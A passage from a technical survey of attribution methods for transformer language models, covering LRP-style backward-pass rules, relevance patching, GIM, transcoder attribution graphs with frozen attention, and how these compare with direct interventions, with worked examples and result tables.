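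For a smooth activation function, the rule replaces the slope with the output divided by the input. SiLU multiplies its input z by σ(z), so the program treats σ(z) as a constant when it computes the gradient. The input then receives exactly the output's relevance, so researchers call this the identity rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the early transformer implementation by Ali and colleagues applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and not to the MLP's activation function.

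For a product, the rule halves the gradient to each factor. Edin and colleagues give an example in which an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to make a query of 12 and by 5 to make a key of 15. The query times the key is 180, and setting the input to zero reduces this to 0. The gradient-times-activation score is 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360, and halving the gradients corrects it to 180.

A small gated unit shows how the last two rules work together. Let the gate be g = x₁ − x₂ and the other factor be u = x₁ + x₂, with output h = SiLU(g) · u. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, g = 1 and u = 3, so h = 0.731 × 3 = 2.19. The altered backward pass has three steps:

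1. Start with a coefficient of 1 at h.
2. Freeze σ(g) at 0.731 and halve the gradient at the product. The coefficient is ½ × 0.731 × 3 = 1.10 for g and ½ × 0.731 × 1 = 0.37 for u.
3. Pass both coefficients back through the linear layer. The coefficient is 1.10 + 0.37 = 1.46 for x₁ and −1.10 + 0.37 = −0.73 for x₂.

Multiplying these coefficients by the inputs gives the scores in the third column. The last column shows how much h falls when the input is set to zero.

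| Input | Ordinary gradient | Altered gradient | Actual fall in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 7.03 | 2.92 | 2.46 |
| x₂ = 1 | −2.05 | −0.73 | −1.33 |
| Sum | 4.98 | 2.19 | 1.13 |

The altered scores sum to h, and here they are also closer to the effects of removing each input. Conservation guarantees only the sum.

### Whether to pass relevance through the softmax

Freezing the attention pattern leaves out everything that determines where a head attends. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) includes it by giving half of the head's relevance to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. The second half is passed back through the softmax and split equally between queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues reported that the method's attributions were more faithful than those of existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

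The softmax rule in You et al. does not conserve relevance locally, although they describe these rules as doing so. It uses the ordinary softmax derivative, so its scores sum to a covariance instead of the relevance received. In the earlier example, where a head has attention logits of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 0, the output is 0.88. The value vectors receive 0.44, and the queries and keys together receive half the covariance, about 0.11. The total is therefore 0.55, compared with 0.88 for a frozen pattern and 1.30 for ordinary gradients. If the head attends almost entirely to one position, the covariance is close to zero and nearly half the relevance is lost.

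You et al. compared the two approaches on BERT-base by masking one token at a time and measuring the change in the output. On film reviews from the SST dataset, the average correlation between the token scores and these changes was 0.52 with the attention pattern frozen and 0.22 with AttnLRP. Freezing helped most in the middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

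A second test gave a different ranking of the methods. It removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves. AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79), and frozen attention did better on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36). On SST, AttnLRP also beat a ranking by the exact single-token effects, which scored 0.78. A method can evidently rank tokens well for removal in groups without predicting the effect of removing each one alone.

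### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought these rules to attribution patching. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the change in a node's activation between two prompts by the LRP coefficient instead of the gradient:

(a′ − a) · ρ

It needs the same three passes as attribution patching.

RelP was tested on indirect object identification (the John-and-Mary task) in eight models, using 100 prompt pairs that swapped the two names. The metric was the difference between the two names' logits. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching, first for plain attribution patching and then for RelP.

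| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
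| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP's largest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. For attention outputs, plain attribution patching was already accurate in most models, and RelP improved on it only slightly. RelP did a little worse than attribution patching in GPT-2 Small but much better in GPT-2 Large. Qwen2-7B, the largest model, remained difficult, with no correlation above 0.63.

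Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the frozen attention pattern among the available rules, but they did not use it in these experiments. The gradient flowed through the softmax as usual, so the scores did not conserve, and conservation alone cannot explain the improvement. In GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates, RelP differed from attribution patching only in the normalisation and activation rules. They did not test these two rules separately. The gain for the residual stream fits the geometric argument that freezing the denominator helps when a patch turns the whole stream. (Correlation also ignores scale, so these figures would be the same if every RelP score were half the true effect.)

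They also used RelP to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. With sparse autoencoder features as nodes, the circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and around 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance. With neurons as nodes, RelP's circuits were more faithful than those from integrated gradients, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance.

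### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method at the same time, used it to argue that neurons can form much smaller circuits than this. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and applied the full set of rules, freezing the RMSNorm denominator, the sigmoid in SiLU and the attention pattern, and halving the gradient at the gated product. They describe the result as a replacement model with the same output as the original but simpler derivatives. They evaluated the circuits on the original model.

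Their justification for halving is conservation. It cancels the doubling in gated MLPs with one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs many.

On subject–verb agreement, setting all but about 200 neurons to their average values left the model's preference for the correct verb nearly intact, and setting only those 200 to their averages nearly removed it. But most of the reduction in circuit size came from the choice of node. Earlier work had used the entries of the MLP's output vector as its "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations before the MLP's last matrix, which made circuits about 100 times smaller even with integrated gradients. RelP then closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

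For edges, they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections. They measured each edge by the share of the final logits that flows through it:

w(s→t) / t × score(t)

The path formula from earlier uses w(s→t), the edge weight from source s to target t, and requires the weights of the edges entering t to sum to t's value. About 100,000 edges recovered more than 80% of the model's performance. Direct edges, with gradients stopped at the MLP layers in between, gave better circuits than total effects did.

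In a case study, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They manually excluded 12 neurons, and the method then found a circuit of 257. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations in any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name other state capitals. Across 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. These results support the roles assigned to the groups, although the researchers chose the groups after seeing the neurons' descriptions.

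### GIM

Edin and colleagues changed the backward pass for a different reason. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), aims to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together. For circuit discovery, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations, along with the normalisation denominators from the original prompt.
2. Start a backward pass from the original output, treating the stored denominators as constants.
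3. At each attention head, recompute the softmax with every attention logit divided by a temperature of 2, and use this flatter pattern for the softmax derivative.
4. Halve the gradient at three products: attention weights and values, queries and keys, and the two factors of a gated MLP.
5. Score each edge by multiplying the change in the upstream node by the altered gradient at the downstream input.

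The temperature addresses attention that moves between similar positions. In the earlier example, the attention weights were 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and the values were 1, 1 and 0. A temperature of 2 flattens the weights to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, which raises the slope for the first logit from 0.0098 to 0.042. Lowering the first two logits by 8 each reduces the output by 0.96. Before any halving, the estimate of this drop improves from 0.16 to 0.67. Lowering only the first logit by 8 reduces the output by 0.02, and the estimate worsens from 0.08 to 0.33. The higher temperature therefore improves estimates of joint effects but worsens estimates of individual ones.

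Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and models with up to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark plots a circuit's faithfulness against its size and reports two scores, the performance ratio, which is the area under the curve (higher is better), and the model distance, which is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). GIM averaged a performance ratio of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. On model distance, GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07, and the plain method scored 0.08.

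A ratio of 2.13 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the correct answer about twice as strongly as the full model does. GIM is good at separating components that help from components that hurt, which is useful for finding what supports an answer, but it was no better than EAP-IG at reproducing the model's behaviour. Edin and colleagues object that model distance penalises methods that find harmful components, because its circuits are built from the absolute sizes of scores. Arora and colleagues also reported an average model distance of 0.08 for RelP on Llama 3.1, the same as for plain edge attribution patching.

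To see which changes mattered, Edin and colleagues scored input tokens and measured how far the output fell when they replaced the highest-scoring ones. For Gemma-2 2B answering yes/no questions, GIM's result was 0.59. This fell to 0.09 without the halving, to 0.37 with the denominators unfrozen, and only to 0.53 with the ordinary softmax derivative restored. In some other cases, restoring that derivative improved the result.

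The changes also depend on one another. Freezing the denominators without the other two changes lowered one Qwen model's score on hate-speech detection from 0.53 to 0.18. This may be because freezing exposes the doubling at products, which ordinary gradients through normalisation hide.

### How far conservation justifies the rules

These methods all freeze the normalisation denominator, but they treat the other operations differently.

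| Method | Attention pattern | Smooth activation | Gated product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Frozen | Ordinary slope | No rule |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Half the relevance, through the softmax | Output ÷ input | Halved |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Ordinary gradient | Output ÷ input | Halved |
| Arora and colleagues | Frozen | Output ÷ input | Halved |
| Edin and colleagues | Temperature of 2, halved | Ordinary slope | Halved |

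Conservation is not enough to show which rule is right. In the gated unit, we could freeze the gate and give all the credit to u, or freeze u and give all the credit to the gate. The scores sum to 2.19 under either rule, as they do with halving. But x₂ scores 0.73 under the first rule, −2.19 under the second and −0.73 with halving, while removing x₂ raises h by 1.33.

The case for halving is that it treats both factors equally. According to Edin and colleagues, Achtibat and colleagues justify it with Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. For a product of two factors with a zero baseline, each factor's average effect is half the product. This justification no longer works when a model computes several products in a row, because the credit each factor gets then depends on how the products are grouped.

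You and colleagues demonstrated this with two digit classifiers that used attention without a softmax. The classifiers had the same weights and computed the same function, but they multiplied the query, key and value matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79, whereas integrated gradients gave the two identical scores.

Halving also assumes that the node affects both factors. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that one component's output may feed the query much more than the key. If it feeds only the query, the ordinary gradient through the query-key product is already exact, and halving makes it half as large as it should be.

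The rules guarantee conservation only when the baseline is zero. Arora and colleagues argue that their scores therefore also satisfy sensitivity, meaning that an input gets a non-zero score if it alone differs from its baseline and this changes the output. Sensitivity can fail when the baseline is a second prompt. In the earlier RMSNorm example, changing only x₂, from 4 to 0, raised the first output from 0.6 to 1, but x₂ scores 0 when the denominator is frozen. RelP and the paired experiments of Arora and colleagues both use a second prompt as the baseline.

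The altered derivative also does not describe how the model responds to a small change. At z = −3, SiLU has a slope of −0.088, but the identity rule uses +0.047. Someone using the coefficient to decide whether to raise or lower z would choose the wrong direction.

Researchers therefore choose rules largely by how well they perform in tests. Edin and colleagues say they developed the softmax change empirically, and they chose the temperature of 2 from results on one model and two datasets. When they later tried other temperatures, the best value varied with the model and the dataset. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the need to choose rules for each architecture as a limitation, and suggest that more careful rules for attention could improve RelP where it gains least.

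## Freezing attention and normalisation to get exact linear edges

LRP makes its scores add up by changing the original model's derivatives. Ameisen and colleagues instead build a substitute model for each prompt, which gives the same output as the original but has only linear connections between its nodes. In this frozen model, multiplying a node's activation by an ordinary gradient gives its exact direct effect on another node. These effects are the edge weights in Anthropic's attribution graphs, before the influence calculation turns them into fractions.

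### Building a substitute for one prompt

The MLPs are the hardest part to make linear. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input while keeping only a few of its hidden units active. These units, called features, each have an encoder vector and a decoder vector. A feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the MLP's input, plus a bias. Its activation equals the pre-activation if that exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. The transcoder's output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

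Replacing an MLP with a transcoder helps, even though both have hidden units with a non-linear activation function, because transcoder features are few enough, and usually interpretable enough, to serve as the nodes of the graph. The non-linearity is then inside the nodes. With sparse autoencoder features on either side of an MLP, it would be on the edges, because each edge would pass through thousands of neurons with their own slopes.

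Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features each have a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of their own layer and of every later layer. They trained them for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for an 18-layer research model. Swapping the transcoder for the MLPs is not accurate enough by itself, since errors in early layers affect everything after them. With the largest transcoder for the research model, which had 10 million features, the modified model's top token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

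The frozen model removes this mismatch for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Compute the transcoder's features from the stored activations and use them in place of the MLPs.
3. Hold every attention pattern and denominator at its stored value.
4. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's output from the true MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant vector.

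The constant vectors in step 4 are the error nodes. With them, every activation and logit matches the original exactly.

This match doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate, because a transcoder that always output zero would also match. The error nodes would then contain the whole output of every MLP. The size of the errors is more informative. The best transcoder for the research model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features.

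### Deriving the edge weight

Take a source feature s with activation aₛ and decoder vector dₛ, and a target feature t in a later layer with encoder vector eₜ and bias bₜ. The source adds aₛdₛ to the residual stream. On its way to the target, this vector can stay in the stream, where it doesn't change, or pass through attention heads. A head multiplies it by a fixed attention weight and by the head's value and output matrices. Normalisation divides it by a fixed number. All of these steps are linear, so a single matrix J, the sum over all the routes, describes what reaches the target. The edge weight is

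A(s → t) = aₛ · (eₜ · J dₛ)

The factor in brackets is the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to aₛ, with gradients stopped at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators. For a cross-layer feature, this factor is a sum over the layers between source and target, each with its own decoder vector and J.

The stream at the target is the sum of everything that earlier nodes have sent there. Taking the dot product with eₜ and adding the bias therefore gives

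pre-activation of t = bₜ + Σₛ A(s → t)

where the sum includes token embeddings and error nodes as well as features. Any constant vectors that the model's other biases add to the stream count as further sources.

For example, suppose the stream at the target's position is (3, 4), so normalising by its length divides it by 5. The target's encoder vector is (−5, 10) and its bias is −1. The source feature is at an earlier position, with an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of (1, 0). It reaches the target only through a head that attends to the source's position with weight 0.5 and swaps the vector's two entries, so the head adds 4 × 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 2) to the stream. The token embedding at the target's position and an error node supply the remaining (3, 2).

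| Source | Vector in the stream | Contribution to the pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (3, 1) | −1 |
| Source feature | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Error node | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Encoder bias | none | −1 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 4 |

The source feature's edge weight is 4 × 0.5 × 10 / 5 = 4. In the frozen model, removing any source changes the pre-activation by exactly its edge weight, and removing several changes it by the sum of their weights. These edges are therefore both accurate and conserved, which is impossible when inputs interact.

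The guarantee covers one step at a time. Removing the source feature and the error node together would lower the pre-activation from 4 to −2, but the activation would stop at 0. An effect that travels through several features can therefore be non-linear even in the frozen model, because features along the way can switch on or off.

A program computes the edges into a target by running one backward pass from the target's encoder vector, with the gradients stopped, and taking dot products of the result with the vectors of all the earlier nodes. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each target needs its own backward pass, so the computation grows with the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes reduce it by starting at the output and computing incoming edges only for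 the most influential nodes.

Exact sums also make it possible to prove what a feature cannot do. Suppose separate features represent the two numbers in an addition problem, and their contributions to a later feature add up. If the later feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems contain the same four numbers and so their pre-activations have the same total. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate features that handle part of the addition, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

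### Earlier versions of the method

Freezing the attention pattern goes back to Elhage and colleagues' 2021 analysis of transformers without MLPs. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, extended the method to models with MLPs and derived the edge weight for ordinary transcoders, whose features each write to one layer. They treated LayerNorm as division by a constant, which they estimated by comparing the vector's length before and after normalisation.

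They mainly wanted to separate what depends on the prompt from what does not. When source and target are at the same position and no attention is involved, the edge weight is the source's activation times dₛ · eₜ, apart from the normalisation constant. The activation varies from prompt to prompt, but the dot product depends only on trained weights. As a test, they tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 Small responds to without reading any text that activates it. Its strongest inputs came from features for semicolons at the current position, and for surnames, years and an opening bracket at earlier positions. They guessed that it detects semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and reading the text that activates it confirmed this.

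Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, developed a similar method that uses transcoders for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs. They proved that a node's activation equals the sum, over every route to it, of the scores of the graph's starting points, such as embeddings and reconstruction errors. Their proof assumes that each node applies a ReLU to a weighted sum with no bias, so the result also follows from Euler's theorem.

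Because the edges add up to the target feature's activation, each edge can be expressed as a share of it. Ge and colleagues studied a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. On a token just after the opening bracket, the main opening-bracket feature contributed 104.1% of the target's activation. After a nested pair of brackets had opened and closed, it contributed 314.2%, because a closing-bracket feature cancelled much of that contribution. The shares are exact, but they are hard to read as percentages when the contributions have opposite signs.

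Ge and colleagues also used the sum to evaluate pruned graphs. The scores of the remaining starting points show how much of the output a pruned graph explains without any ablation, so backup components can't distort the result. However, this only measures how much of the frozen model the graph explains. Detecting a difference between the frozen model and the original requires intervening in the original.

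### What freezing removes

The frozen model agrees with the original on the prompt it was built for but can diverge elsewhere, so Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation. The edges are exact for the frozen model, and the remaining error is the difference between that model and the original.

Part of the difference comes from the denominators. Removing the source feature in the example changes the stream from (3, 4) to (3, 2), which reduces its length from 5 to about 3.6. The original model would divide by this new length, giving the target a pre-activation of 0.39. The frozen model still divides by 5 and predicts 0. A node that acts mainly by changing the stream's length, like x₂ in the earlier (3, 4) example, gets no attribution for that effect.

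Frozen attention can hide a larger effect. Suppose the token embedding at the target's position also supplies the query that makes the head attend to the source feature, and that a different token would lower the attention weight from 0.5 to 0.1. With the denominator held at 5, the source's contribution would fall from 4 to 0.8. The graph omits this effect and shows only the embedding's edge weight of −1, so the embedding appears to suppress the target even though the target depends on it.

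Ameisen and colleagues give a case where this omission makes the graph useless. Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied this word, which is the interesting part. Earlier research on small transformers had already explained this kind of copying, called induction, in which a head attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current token and copies it.

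The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku picks option B, 1945, and the graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that knowledge affects the answer by directing attention.

Error nodes leave a different part of the computation unexplained. Ge and colleagues call them "uninterpretable leaf nodes" and remove them before looking for a circuit. In the example, the error node supplies 2 of the target's pre-activation of 4, so the graph doesn't explain half of it.

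The features may also divide up the computation differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues looked at twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, because each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this kind of mismatch is a general risk with transcoders. A transcoder is wider than the MLP it replaces and often uses different non-linear units, so it can learn to match the MLP's outputs through computations that the MLP could not implement.

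### How well the original model agrees with the graph

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output responded as predicted. One test used the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and then to the answer. The researchers reversed the sign of each feature group's activations. Suppressing a word's features suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA", as the graph predicts.

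One test in Haiku used the sum 36 + 59. The graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model confidently answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92. The final digit and the approximate size seem to be computed separately, but the graph did not predict the exact answer.

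These tests are weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns at their original values, so testing a direct edge checks little more than the fixed weights used to compute it. If the graph has a path from A to B to C, suppressing A is almost certain to change B as predicted. They acknowledge this and say that the informative part is whether C and the output also respond as expected. They also chose the range of layers for each intervention to get the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's answer. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

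A broader experiment compared the frozen model with the original directly. The researchers made the same change at a single token in both models and compared the effects in later layers. They either altered an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or added a random vector. Attention patterns were again the same in both models.

One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, meaning the angle between them was about 37 degrees. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, which is what this angle alone would produce if the changes were equally large.

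Agreement fell with distance because the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, while its size could become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arose because the normalisation denominators were frozen. In the frozen model, the denominators do not adjust to rescale a change that increases the length of the residual stream vector.

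Larger transcoders did not solve the problem. The direction was about equally accurate for all transcoder sizes, perhaps slightly less so for the largest, and the errors in magnitude were worse for larger transcoders. Ordinary per-layer transcoders gave similar results overall, but in the largest ones the errors grew slightly faster after several layers. Adding features reduces the reconstruction error on normal text, but evidently does not make the frozen model respond to changes as the original does.

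A single edge, or a path that ends within a few layers, is therefore a much safer prediction about the original model than a path through most of its layers. Even a single edge relies on attention staying the same, which none of these experiments tested.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds an explanation of where heads attend. It explains the attention logits (the scores that go into the softmax) rather than trying to linearise the softmax itself, using a decomposition that Ge and colleagues had also used.

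Apart from a constant scaling factor, a head's score for a pair of positions is qᵀWk. Here q is the stream at the position that is attending, k is the stream at the position that might receive attention, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in q when k is fixed, and linear in k when q is fixed. Now write each stream as a sum of features, with q = Σₘ fₘuₘ and k = Σₙ gₙvₙ, where f and g are activations and u and v are the features' vectors. Multiplying out gives

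score = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ gₙ (uₘᵀ W vₙ)

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the factor in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Biases and reconstruction errors pair with the features in the same way. If a normalisation layer precedes the head, the method first replaces it with a linear version.

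The terms sum exactly to the score. Ordinary gradient-times-activation would count the 3 twice, giving 3 to the query feature and another 3 to the key feature. Scoring the pair avoids having to divide the 3 between them, but it produces many more numbers. With 100 active features on each side, one head has 10,000 pairs for every pair of positions.

To use these scores in a graph, a researcher also needs to know which heads carry each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge that skips many layers combines very many routes through heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The attention part of an edge is then a sum of one term per head, and they call these terms "head loadings".

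This choice loses an advantage of the original method, linear edges through the MLPs, because sparse autoencoders do not replace the MLPs. The scores become gradient estimates that may hold only for the prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that used transcoders, one with a trained replacement for the attention layers and one with sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs. Both accumulated more error from layer to layer, so error nodes dominated their graphs.

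### The Aunt Sally example

With the new method, the "Sally" example has two stages. At the first mention, heads move information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side paired with features on the key side for titles before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The "Sally" position then has features that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle.

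At the second "Aunt", the attention scores of other heads combine a general bias towards names with a specific bias towards the names of aunts and uncles. Both biases favour "Sally", so the heads attend to that name and copy it to the output.

Kamath and colleagues tested the second stage by suppressing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores. They did not change the information that the heads copy. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally", which supports the claim that these features direct the heads' attention.

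The intervention had to cover about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Interventions with all patterns frozen cannot detect this kind of compensation.

Ge and colleagues had found a similar mechanism in GPT-2 Small, on a sentence that mentions "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", the model predicts "M". The most important feature pairs in the relevant head's attention score matched a feature for "Web" at the current position with a feature at the first "M" that indicates the previous token was "Web".

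### What remains untraced in attention

The pair scores explain what goes into the softmax, but not the competition between positions that follows. A score of 5 gives a weight of 0.99 if the only competitor has a score of 0, but 0.5 if the competitor also has 5. Explaining why a head attends to one word may therefore require explaining why it ignores the others. Pair scores, including negative ones, are available for every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way of finding the suppressed alternatives that matter.

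Their account of the "Sally" example also omits position. If the text mentioned several aunts, the model would probably need to prefer the most recent one. Many models encode position by rotating the query and key vectors. Position then affects the scores without being part of the residual stream, so features of the stream cannot fully explain its effect.

Error nodes also still leave gaps in the explanation. In the multiple-choice example, the new method shows that heads attend to the option whose tokens have active "correct answer" features. Moving these features to a different option changes the model's answer. The "correct answer" features seem to arise from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues could not determine how the model matches the year to the question.

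### Whether a graph explains the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues think a full explanation of a model's behaviour would be an algorithm that runs from input to output and works in essentially the same way as the model. Their own attribution graphs fall short of this because an edge weight does not specify how to compute the target from its sources.

Transcoder graphs come closer, because the function at each node is known. It adds the incoming contributions and the bias, then applies the threshold. An unpruned graph is therefore enough to recompute the output for the original prompt. Any other prompt requires new attention patterns, denominators and error vectors, which only the original model can supply. If "Sally" became "Mary" in the example, the old graph would contain no rule for finding the new name. Query-key attributions identify only some of the ingredients of such a rule.

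Ameisen and colleagues accept a similar limitation. Their long-term goal is to find interpretable units whose connections hold on every prompt, but they say their graphs are valid only locally. The products of decoder and encoder vectors that Dunefsky and colleagues separated out are the same on every prompt, but in the research model, many of the largest positive ones joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. These connections probably have no effect on real text, and removing them requires statistics about which features occur together.

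Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to decompose the model's own parameters. This avoids training a substitute with a different architecture, but it loses the exact edges that transcoders provide.

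## How the methods compare with direct interventions

Researchers check attribution scores against direct interventions in two ways. A component test compares each score with the effect of patching that component alone. A circuit test keeps only the top-scoring components, sets all the others to their baselines at once, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains.

A method can estimate single-patch effects accurately and still select a poor circuit, or do the reverse. Let y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.1x₃, with all three inputs at 1 and baselines of 0, so y = 1.1. Exact patching of one input at a time gives effects of 0, 0 and 0.1, because either x₁ or x₂ alone is enough to keep the first term at 1. This ranks x₃ first, but a circuit of x₃ alone outputs 0.1, or 9% of the full value. Integrated gradients, moving all three inputs together from their baselines, gives scores of 0.5, 0.5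 and 0.1. The first two scores are each wrong by 0.5 as estimates of single-patch effects, yet a circuit of x₁ alone outputs 1, or 91% of the full value.

Scale also affects only one of the tests. Doubling every score makes the scores inaccurate as estimates but doesn't change their ranking or the circuits selected from it.

### Errors on single heads

Zhang and Wang ran a component test on attention heads in fourteen combinations of model and task. The measure is again the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, shown in the table as a percentage of the range of true effects. If the true effects run from −0.5 to 1.5 and the five scores are off by 0.3 on average, the error is 15%. The Hessian columns show results with the second-order term added in one step or in five. Integrated gradients (IG) moves one head at a time through ten points.

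| Model and task | Plain attribution patching | Hessian, 1 step | Hessian, 5 steps | IG, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John-and-Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, John-and-Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 39.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
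| Qwen2.5-1.5B, John-and-Mary | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, John-and-Mary | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John-and-Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
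| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | 71.4 |

The five-step correction beat plain attribution patching wherever Zhang and Wang ran it. It was statistically tied with integrated gradients on seven of the nine combinations where they ran both, and beat it on the other two.

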